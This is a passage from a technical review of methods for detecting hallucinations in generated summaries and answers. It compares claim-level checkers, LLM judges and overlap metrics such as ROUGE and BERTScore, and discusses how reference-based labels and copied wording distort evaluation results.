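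Combining precision and recall makes QuestEval a broader measure of summary quality, but not a better detector of hallucinations. On a labelled set of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the full score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.465 for precision alone and 0.305 for recall alone. A summary's recall can fall simply because it leaves something out. Recall also measures only whether the summary contains an answer, not whether that answer is right.

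### FActScore and FENICE: one claim at a time

A sentence can be partly right, and a single verdict on it hides which part. *FActScore* (2023) therefore breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen body of knowledge. The score is

number of supported facts / total number of facts

The method is easy to apply by hand to candidates A and C, with the hotel article as the body of knowledge.

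| Candidate | Claim | Supported by the article? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Councillors rejected a hotel | No |
| A | The hotel would be new | Yes |
| A | The hotel would be at East Cliff | Yes |
| C | Councillors approved a hotel | Yes |
| C | The hotel would be new | Yes |
| C | The hotel would be at East Cliff | Yes |
| C | East Cliff is in Bournemouth | No |

A scores 2/3, or 0.67, and C scores 3/4, or 0.75. The list of claims is much more useful than these totals because it distinguishes a reversed vote from an extra place name. The totals are close because every claim has equal weight, which is one of three assumptions that *OpenFActScore* (2025) identifies in the method. The others are that nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, and that pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap.

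The scores also depend on how finely the text is split. If we treated A as two claims, that councillors rejected a new hotel and that it was planned for East Cliff, its score would fall to 0.5. As a single claim, A would score 0. If we checked C against an encyclopedia instead of the article, the claim about Bournemouth would have support and C could score 1. FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

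Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, combined this splitting with SummaC's entailment. A language model extracts the claims from a summary. For each claim, FENICE finds the article sentence with the highest value of

probability of support − probability of contradiction

The subtraction penalizes a claim more for contradicting the article than for being absent from it. FENICE then replaces pronouns and descriptions in that sentence with what they refer to. In the hotel article, this would turn "make way for it" into "make way for a four-star hotel". If the score is still below 0.8, FENICE also tries passages of five sentences and the whole article. The final score is the average over all claims, and the user can see which passage supports each one.

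Checking every claim takes more work. *MiniCheck*, a 2024 paper on cheaper fact-checking, gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which each contain 26 to 41 atomic facts. Checking each fact against five documents requires 130 to 205 separate judgments for one biography.

### MiniCheck: harder training examples

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model designed to offer the benefit of claim-by-claim checking without splitting sentences into claims. It is meant to verify several facts in a sentence at once, even if the evidence for each is spread across the source. In one example, a summary says that some airlines blame weather and labor problems, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and disputes only the labor one. A checker has to combine several remarks to find the mistake.

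Few human-labelled datasets contain such cases, so the developers had GPT-4 help write them. The process starts with a claim written by a person:

1. Split the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. Write a document that includes all these sentences, and label the claim "supported".
4. Write another version of the document without one of the sentences, check that the fact has lost its support, and label the claim "unsupported".

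The two documents are nearly alike but have opposite labels, so a model cannot succeed by matching topics or vocabulary. A second process removes sentences from real articles. The two processes produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. The best version of the resulting checker has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 355 million for AlignScore.

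### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A user prompts it with the source and the candidate and asks whether the source supports everything in the candidate. The same model can grade other qualities with a different prompt, and it can explain its grades in writing.

The prompt also determines which family of metrics the judge belongs to. A judge given a reference answer is reference-based, even if it is told to assess factuality, while one given only the source and the candidate is reference-free. This affects the verdict because a reference can omit details the source supports and add details it doesn't support, as XSum's references often do. If the prompt includes neither the reference nor the source, the judge can only use what it learned in training, so it measures factuality in the strict sense, not faithfulness.

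*Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, lists the usual objections to LLM judges: they are expensive, their reasoning is opaque, and their verdicts can vary between prompts or runs. A judge's written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but a person can still check it.

### What each design gives the user

| Method | What the user gets | How it handles the source |
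| --- | --- | --- |
| FactKB | One score | Summary and article share 512 tokens |
| FactCC | A verdict on each sentence; FactCCX adds highlights | Whole article in one input, up to BERT's 512 tokens |
| SummaC | One score, with a matrix behind it | One sentence at a time, any length |
| QAGS, QuestEval | One score, with questions and answers | Answers each question from the article |
| AlignScore | One score, with a value for each sentence | Chunks of about 350 tokens, any length |
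| MiniCheck | A verdict on each sentence | One document at a time |
| FENICE | A score for each claim, with the matching passage | Single sentences, then longer passages |
| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt requests, including reasons | As much as fits in the prompt |

SummaC-Conv is harder to interpret than the simpler version, SummaC-ZS, because its score for a summary sentence does not come from any one article sentence. SummaC-ZS is therefore a better choice for a user who wants to locate an error.

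Speed differs greatly even among the smaller models. Laban and colleagues timed several on the same graphics card, using CNN/Daily Mail articles. FactCC processed 13,900 documents a minute, SummaC about 430 and QuestEval 23. At those rates, a million summaries would take FactCC a little over an hour, SummaC a day and a half, and QuestEval a month. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses metrics to score large numbers of summaries as training data for a summarizer. It leaves out question-based metrics because they require a lot of computation and because no question generator trained on one of its datasets was available.

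### Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets. They cover news and dialogue summaries, answers that language models wrote with or without retrieved documents, and claims from Wikipedia. Most of the text comes from fairly recent models, unlike the summaries in FactCollect. The table gives results from 2024 and the cost of checking all 13,000 test examples.

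| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval, a later question-based metric | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. QAFactEval, a question-based metric, was less accurate here than AlignScore and MiniCheck, and more expensive. This casts doubt on the claim in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues that question-based metrics are the most effective tools for assessing factual consistency.

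The two SummaC versions ranked in the opposite order on Laban and colleagues' own benchmark, where SummaC-Conv led by 74.4% to 72.1%. This may be partly because Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, whereas the 2024 test always used the midpoint of each checker's scale. Using the midpoint is closer to ordinary practice, because people who run a checker on new text rarely have labelled examples for choosing a threshold.

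The developers also tested whether splitting sentences into claims improved accuracy. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 and SummaC-Conv's by 3.3. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. Splitting a text is therefore mainly useful for locating its errors.

### FaithLens and the results from 2025 and 2026

Small checkers such as MiniCheck give a verdict without a reason. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give both. They started with public training examples and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a line of reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each. They discarded examples whose verdict was wrong or whose explanation did not make the right verdict more probable. After a third filter to keep the examples varied, 28,000 of the original 52,000 remained.

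After fine-tuning on these examples, FaithLens was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward. An answer earned one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led a weaker, untrained model to the right verdict. The last reward is a practical way to judge explanations without human raters, but it measures whether an explanation persuades another model of the correct verdict, not whether it describes how FaithLens reached its own.

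Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on HoVer, which requires several steps of reasoning, and on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact with 11 datasets. An earlier audit had found that 9.1% of the original LLM-AggreFact examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the faithful and hallucinated classes, and the cost of 1,200 checks where they reported it.

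| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | – |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | – |
| o3 as a judge | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

These figures are not comparable with the balanced accuracies from 2024, because the measure, the test examples and the version of MiniCheck all differ. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are about equal in the table. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 datasets, and FaithLens made up the difference mainly on XSum and meeting summaries. The comparison includes no judge newer than GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's result weakens the argument that LLM judges are too expensive, since it came within two points of the top score at a twelfth of GPT-5.2's cost.

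XSum remains difficult. FaithLens scored 79.0 on its summaries and GPT-5.2 only 72.7, while the best result, from OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, was 81.5.

Three human raters compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o on 120 examples. They found FaithLens's explanations more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4o's explanations were slightly more readable. But GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and GPT-4.1 graded GPT-5.2's explanations higher than FaithLens's (94.4 versus 90.4).

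### Where FactKB stands

Neither comparison included FactKB, so its accuracy on LLM-AggreFact is unknown. It beat SummaC on FactCollect, but that result does not show how it would compare with AlignScore, MiniCheck or FaithLens, which also beat SummaC or came later.

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, did run FactKB alongside these newer checkers, but for a different purpose. They had Llama-3-8B write several summaries of each group of news articles, then built a new summary from the sentences that scored best for relevance and factuality and repeated each other least. The table gives the average scores on Multi-News, a dataset of such groups.

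| Scorer | Llama's own summary | Summary built from selected sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC | 38 | 54 |
| AlignScore | 59 | 73 |
| MiniCheck | 60 | 83 |
| FaithLens | 69 | 95 |
| FactKB | 91 | 98 |

All five scorers rate the selected sentences higher, but their average faithfulness scores for Llama's own summaries differ by more than 50 points. These averages do not show which scorer is most accurate. The same set of summaries can score 91 on FactKB and 60 on MiniCheck, and FactKB's high scores leave little room to register further improvement.

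## How well overlap scores track hallucinations that people have marked

Several studies have tested overlap scores on generated texts in which people marked the hallucinations. Some compared the text with a reference, and others with the source.

### ROUGE labels in question answering

Much recent work on hallucination concerns models that answer factual questions from memory. Researchers build detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in the model, and to test a detector they need to know which answers are false. Many teams compute ROUGE-L between each answer and the dataset's short reference answer, and label every answer that scores below some threshold a hallucination, instead of checking the answers by hand. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four detector papers from 2024 that set this threshold at 0.3 or 0.5.

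*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the practice on about 11,600 questions from three datasets: NQ-Open, which contains real Google searches, the quiz collection TriviaQA, and SQuAD, whose questions are longer. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered them. ROUGE-L labelled each answer using a threshold of 0.3, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as an LLM judge, labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations, although a model that declines to answer has asserted nothing false. (*CHORD* (2026), which presents a newer detector, groups refusals with correct answers instead.)

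Three volunteers then checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The table shows how well each set of labels matched theirs, with hallucinations as the class to detect. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The volunteers' kappa with one another was 0.80.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
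| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers. ROUGE would then have flagged 167 of the 200, including 67 of the wrong answers and 100 that people accepted. The judge would also have caught 67, with only 24 false alarms. (One passage of the paper credits ROUGE with high precision and blames it for missing hallucinations, which is the reverse of the table.)

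The researchers deliberately picked many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the sample was not random. The answers can't all be such cases, though the paper's appendix describes the whole set that way. If the two had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have flagged each wrong answer, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91. The counts above imply between 76 and 130 disagreements.

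Even so, a sample with this many disagreements makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. Over the full datasets, with the judge's labels used in place of human ones, ROUGE had an average precision of 0.63 on Mistral's answers and 0.73 on Llama's. The 0.40 therefore suggests that ROUGE errs by flagging far too much, but it doesn't measure ROUGE's usual error rate.

### Why long answers look false

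Most of the false alarms came from length. Suppose the reference is a single word and the model's answer has n words, one of which is that word. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/n, so

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

This score drops below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words, even if the answer is true. *The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of this error and two others. The scores in the table follow from the ROUGE-L formula.

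| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Hallucinated | Right |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucinated | Right |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct | Wrong |

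Mistral often wrote full sentences even though the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer. It answered only 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly by ROUGE's labels, but 39.0% by the judge's. Llama's figures were 24.2% and 43.2%. When the prompt included examples of very short answers, Llama's figures were almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

A test with repeated text isolates the effect of length. "It appeared in 1813" has four words and a ROUGE-L of 0.4 against the reference "1813". Written twice in a row, it has eight words and a score of 0.22, which changes its label from correct to hallucinated. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers in this way and measured the AUROC of an unnamed detector. The detector appeared to improve, although repetition had not made any answer more or less true. Its AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and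 to 0.964 after four. It also rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA.

### What the labels do to the detectors

If ROUGE mostly labels long answers as false, a detector can succeed by measuring length. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten answers to the same question. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal vectors.

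| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of words or word pieces in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length alone predicts ROUGE's labels better than any of the detectors does. Semantic entropy ranks last against those labels but first against the judge's, so a team that used ROUGE to choose among these methods would have chosen badly.

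Perplexity fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The abstract reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so perplexity's loss of about three-quarters of its lead over chance is more informative than either percentage.

Detector scores also fell much less for Llama when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. Averaged over the three datasets, three of the six detectors did slightly better with the judge's labels. When the prompt included examples of short answers, each detector's average AUROC differed by no more than about 0.03 between the two sets of labels. So ROUGE overstated the detectors' performance mainly where the model's answers were wordy, although the detectors for Mistral still scored lower with the judge's labels even when the prompt included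 the examples.

The judge's prompt contains the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, so the judge is also a reference-based metric. The study therefore compares two ways of using the same reference, which limits what it can show about references. If a reference is wrong or out of date, both sets of labels will tend to be wrong too.

The paper also compared other metrics with the judge's labels, and ROUGE did well in this comparison. The table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets, again without examples in the prompt. UniEval is a trained evaluator, and the paper used its factual consistency version.

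| Metric | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore would have made the labels worse. SummaC, the entailment method for summaries, was at a disadvantage because these tests had no article to check against. It presumably had only the short reference answer, and an answer such as "1813" does not entail a full sentence about Jane Austen.

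An AUROC above 0.8 alongside a kappa of only 0.14 suggests that much of the low agreement comes from the threshold. ROUGE ranks answers reasonably well, but 0.3 is the wrong threshold for long answers.

### Choosing a better threshold

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much a better threshold would help. They had three small models each answer 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). One annotator labelled all 900 answers by checking them against the reference, then against outside sources if the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.81. These labels suit this test better than the 200 in the earlier study because the answers were not selected for their disagreements.

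Valjakka and colleagues picked the ROUGE-L and BERTScore thresholds that worked best on two-thirds of each model's answers and applied them to the rest. The table gives kappa with the human labels.

| Labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| GPT-5-mini, flagging whatever the reference does not support | 0.530 | 0.498 | 0.194 |
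| GPT-5-mini, flagging only contradictions and false claims | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.626 |

Tuning brings overlap scores closer to human hallucination labels, but a well-instructed judge still matches those labels much better. METEOR did no better than the best of these overlap results.

The tuned thresholds for ROUGE-L were very low, about 0.03 for Mistral and 0.07 for the other two models. With a one-word reference, an answer that contains the word passes a threshold of 0.07 if it has up to 27 words, and a threshold of 0.03 if it has up to 65. The test then does little more than check whether the answer and reference share a word. A false answer can easily share a word with the right one, so the main error is now missed hallucinations instead of false alarms. On Mistral's answers, ROUGE-L missed 81 of 153 hallucinations and raised only 12 false alarms.

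No choice of threshold can fix the problem shown in the last two rows of the table. A short reference contains only the answer, so any scorer that penalises content that is not in the reference also penalises true elaboration. Changing the criterion in the judge's prompt brought a large gain, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore have no prompt to change. A separate test showed that the gain did not come from the second prompt's extra detail.

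Overlap with a reference is a more defensible measure when only one output can be right. In speech recognition, the reference is a transcript of what the speaker said, so it also records the source. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations that people marked in the output of seven speech recognizers, compared seven simple scores with those marks. Most of the scores, including BERTScore and character error rate, had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.8. This is useful for screening, but at an AUROC of 0.75, a score would rank a hallucinated transcript as better than one without hallucinations in a quarter of such pairs.

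Researchers are slowly moving away from using overlap scores to label answers. *CHORD* uses an LLM judge for its labels, citing the noise in ROUGE-L. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), published about a year earlier, still labelled answers by ROUGE-L or an exact match with the reference.

### References that reward invention

References in question answering are usually true but too short, whereas reference summaries may contain information that the source does not. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found unsupported words in 76.9% of XSum's references, and most of these were additions. Annotators agreed on at least one addition in 73.1% of the references, while only 7.4% misused material from the article. The additions were generally true, since journalists had written them, but a program given only the article can only guess at them.

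Such guesses raise a summary's score on reference-based metrics. The table shows how three candidate summaries would score if the reference, the newspaper's own summary, had been "councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth".

| Candidate | Faithful to the article? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth | Adds a place name | 1 | 1 |
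| councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in blackpool | No | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff | Yes | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The program that keeps to the article scores lowest. The one that guesses the wrong town scores higher because its "in" matches the reference and its summary is the right length. Tuning a summarizer on these scores would train it to add a town even when the article doesn't name one.

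Maynez and colleagues describe an article about the London mayoral contest that never gave the year of the election. The reference summary included "2016", and so did a summary by a GPT-based model. The year therefore counted as a match, although the model's sentence described a bid by a nonexistent Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, to become Labour's candidate.

Over their whole collection, ROUGE and BERTScore, both computed against the reference, had Spearman correlations with human judgments of faithfulness of 0.16 to 0.20 and 0.19, respectively. An entailment model that compared the summary with the article reached 0.43. They then used that model to choose the best-supported of four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with always using the strongest system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9, so anyone relying only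 on ROUGE would have rejected the change. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores.

Comparing the candidate with the source avoids the problem of bad references. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) replaced a growing share of the references with three random sentences from the article. ROUGE-1 became worse at ranking systems by relevance, meaning how well their summaries cover the main points. A score based on the article's most distinctive words and phrases was unaffected because it doesn't use the reference. The experiment did not directly measure hallucination, and the random sentences were faithful to the article because they were taken from it.

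### Counting words shared with the source

Moving from the reference to the source changes one of the two choices behind a metric and leaves the other alone. The simplest version is the share of the candidate's words that occur anywhere in the source. For the hotel article, treating different forms of a word as different words, it gives these results:

| Candidate | Faithful to the article? | Share of words in the article |
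| --- | --- | --- |
| councillors voted to approve three victorian hotels | No | 1.00 |
| councillors approved a four-star hotel at east cliff | Yes | 0.88 |
| councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff | Yes | 0.75 |
| A: councillors rejected a new hotel at east cliff | No | 0.75 |
| C: councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth | Adds a place name | 0.60 |
| C with "after a bribe from the developer" | No | 0.44 |
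| B: plans to replace three old hotels got the go-ahead | Yes | 0.33 |

The score now drops for the added town and the invented bribe, and it rises for "four-star", which looked like an error when compared with the reference. It does not detect the reversed verb in A. Matching dictionary forms would help slightly, because "approved" would then match the article's "approve". B still comes last because it is a paraphrase. The new sentence in the top row takes every word from the article but is false, because the three Victorian hotels are the ones due for demolition.

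How well such a score works in practice therefore depends on which errors a system makes. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, found a case where it worked surprisingly well. The travel site trivago uses a language model to write highlights, single sentences that advertise a hotel based on its description. For each of 120 highlights, between 19 and 22 people who had passed an attention check judged whether it contained a hallucination or a contradiction. The researchers preserved disagreements by using the percentage of people who saw an error as the human score. The table gives the strength of each metric's Spearman correlation with this human score. Every metric compared the highlight with the hotel's description.

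| Metric | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment, newer model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Shared words | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L, best of three versions | 0.56 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| LaBSE, one vector per text | 0.12 |
| Entailment, older model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

With only 120 texts, a correlation of 0.63 has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so the top few metrics are not clearly different. The gap between the two entailment models is far too large to be chance. Both are designed for the same task, but the older one gave nearly every highlight a probability close to 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking them. The type of method is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a new kind of text. Counting words involves no training data, so it avoids the problem of training data that doesn't match the new text.

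A second round of annotation suggests why counting worked. Crowd workers marked errors in 496 highlights. They marked 20% as containing information missing from the description, 19% as misleading because they took something out of context, and only 7% as contradicting the description. In one of the paper's examples, a highlight for a hotel in Dubai promises views across the Hudson River. A metric can flag this error without interpreting the sentence, because the description never mentions the Hudson. These percentages are rough, because only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when trivago's experts reviewed a sample of the marks, they found that slightly over half were not errors.

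Schmidtová and colleagues recommend reporting word overlap when nothing better is available, but warn that negation easily makes it unreliable. Their recommendation seems fair for advertising copy that stays close to its source, but it would be risky for text in which "pets are not allowed" might become "pets are allowed".

### Matching vectors with the source

BERTScore can also compare a text with its source, and the results vary more than the trivago study suggests. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a version that compares a chatbot's reply with the passage it was supposed to use. They used Begin, a human-labelled set of replies from three dialogue collections, and question-answering and dialogue examples from HaluEval, a benchmark with hallucinations written by ChatGPT.

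Their main table reports average scores for BERTScore and the LLM judge on different scales. BERTScore's 0.65 is the area under a precision-recall curve, while the judge's 0.74 is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. A table in the appendix gives weighted F1 for both methods. The main table calls the judge GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o-mini.

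| Examples | BERTScore against the passage | GPT-4o-mini as a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begin, CMU | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.76 | 0.66 |

In the first two rows, BERTScore seems to do about as well as the judge, but the threshold that gave the best F1 made it flag practically every reply in all three parts of Begin. Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of success a mirage. On TopicalChat, for example, BERTScore flagged 3,804 replies and passed one. About 82% of the replies in that set are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would also have a weighted F1 of 0.74. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where about 61% are hallucinated, flagging practically everything gives a weighted F1 of only 0.47. Balanced accuracy would be about 50% on all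 three parts.

BERTScore separated hallucinated from correct answers in HaluEval's question-answering examples, where it scored 0.76 and beat the judge. The two classes are equally common there, so it could not have scored well by flagging every answer. However, *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects meaning rather than length. On HaluEval's dialogue examples, BERTScore scored only 0.60.

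### What FRANK shows about overlap

The FRANK benchmark of news summaries is more detailed because its annotators marked the type of each error. Pagnoni and colleagues used BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE to score summaries against the reference, and BERTScore to score them against the article. The table gives partial Pearson correlations between these scores and human judgments.

| Metric | Compared with | All | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
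| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| METEOR | Reference | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore, recall | Article | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore, precision | Article | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The three word-counting metrics track the human scores slightly, but none explains more than about 2% of the variation in them. BERTScore's precision explains about 7%, and it had the highest Pearson correlation of any metric in the 2021 study. FactCC ranked summaries better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.24 for BERTScore's precision. FactKB later did much better than both.

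When BERTScore compares a summary with its source article, precision tracks the hallucinations people have marked better than recall does. Zhang and colleagues had found that recall matched human ratings better when BERTScore compared text with a reference. Recall does worse against the source because a good summary leaves out most of the article, which lowers recall without making the summary less faithful.

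BERTScore differs from the other three metrics in this table in both its method and the text it compares against, so the table alone cannot separate the effects of the two. *FFCI* tested each metric against both the reference and the article. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore did worse against the whole article than against the reference, and best against single sentences of the article. An article of several hundred words contains a match for almost anything, so whether a metric uses the whole article or single sentences matters as much as whether it uses the article or the reference.

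Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and found that nearly all of BERTScore's correlation came from out-of-article content and garbled grammar. It responded only weakly to wrong relations, names and circumstances. ROUGE-L was also best at detecting unsupported content, and its correlation with errors in relations, names and circumstances was negative. As in the hotel table, overlap scores detect material from outside the source but tend to miss source material that has been combined wrongly.

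### When copying is a sign of faithfulness

The pointer-generator network, one of the systems in FRANK, can copy words directly from the article, so its output shows which errors copying prevents. On CNN/Daily Mail it copied long passages, often whole sentences. Only 26% of its summaries contained an error, compared with 75% for a similar system that could not copy. Just 4% of its errors were content that was not in the article. Most of the rest were wrong names or attributes (46%) and references to people or things that the summary had not introduced (39%). Such unexplained references naturally occur when a sentence is copied without its context.

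On XSum, the same kind of system made errors in 97% of its summaries. XSum's one-line references share little wording with their articles, so a model trained on them learns to combine scattered words from the article with words of its own. Maynez and colleagues also tested this system on XSum. Of the four systems they compared, it had the lowest rate of additions (63.3% of summaries) and the highest rate of misused source material (19.9%), so copying slightly reduced additions but did not prevent misuse of the source.

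Copying is therefore a fair sign of faithfulness when the candidate copies whole sentences or long unbroken passages, or when a system's typical fault is adding things, as with the hotel highlights. Single-word overlap is much weaker evidence because it ignores how the words fit together. It misses the error when a summary swaps two names, drops a "not" or attaches a true detail to the wrong event. The problem grows with the length of the source, since a larger vocabulary can form more false sentences.

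Low overlap with the source is also ambiguous, because the writer may have invented something or only used other words, as in candidate B. If the source is a table or a text in another language, even a perfect candidate may share few words with it. For a user with no better tool, the most practical use of source overlap is to list the names, numbers and other content words in the candidate that never occur in the source. A person can check these in seconds, and many of the additions will be among them. The list would include "bournemouth", "bribe" and "rejected", alongside harmless words such as "new". It would be empty for "councillors voted to approve three victorian hotels".

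## How source-based scorers go wrong

A source-based scorer makes the right comparison, between the generated text and its source, but its score can still depend on features that only correlate with faithfulness, such as copied wording. Even when the score correctly reflects whether the source supports the text, it can mislead a user who wants to know whether the text is true or complete.

### Copied wording as a shortcut

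In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested whether FactCC and DAE, two leading scorers of the time, measured much more than copying. They used CNN/Daily Mail summaries that 16 systems had written and people had rated for faithfulness. For comparison, they computed each summary's "density", the average length of the passages it copies from the article. The false sentence "councillors voted seven to three on monday to reject a four-star hotel at east cliff" copies runs of eight and six words from the hotel article, so its density is 7. Candidate B, the fair paraphrase, shares only isolated words with the article and has a density of 1.

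FactCC's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.36, and DAE's at 0.38. Density, which doesn't measure meaning, did about as well as DAE and better than FactCC. The last two columns of the table give the share of system pairs that each measure ranked in the same order as people.

| Measure | Correlation with density | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
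| Density | – | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 0.59 | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 0.76 | 80% | 38% |
| Model retrained to ignore density | 0.28 | 85% | 59% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, summaries that copy more are more faithful, so even a perfect scorer would show some correlation with density. A correlation therefore does not prove that a scorer relies on copying. The last column is better evidence. Among faithful systems that all copy little, density no longer helps, and both scorers did worse than chance.

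The retrained model learned from FactCC's artificial examples, with an extra component trained to predict density from the model's internal vectors. Training also adjusted the vectors to make that prediction fail. Without the extra component, the same model ranked only 28% of the difficult pairs correctly, so the shortcut was at least partly avoidable.

Durmus and colleagues found similar shortcuts in scorers for chatbot replies. On one dataset, a simple combination of a reply's length and perplexity matched human ratings better than any of the three trained scorers did. But those ratings were for general quality, so the result is less relevant to hallucination.

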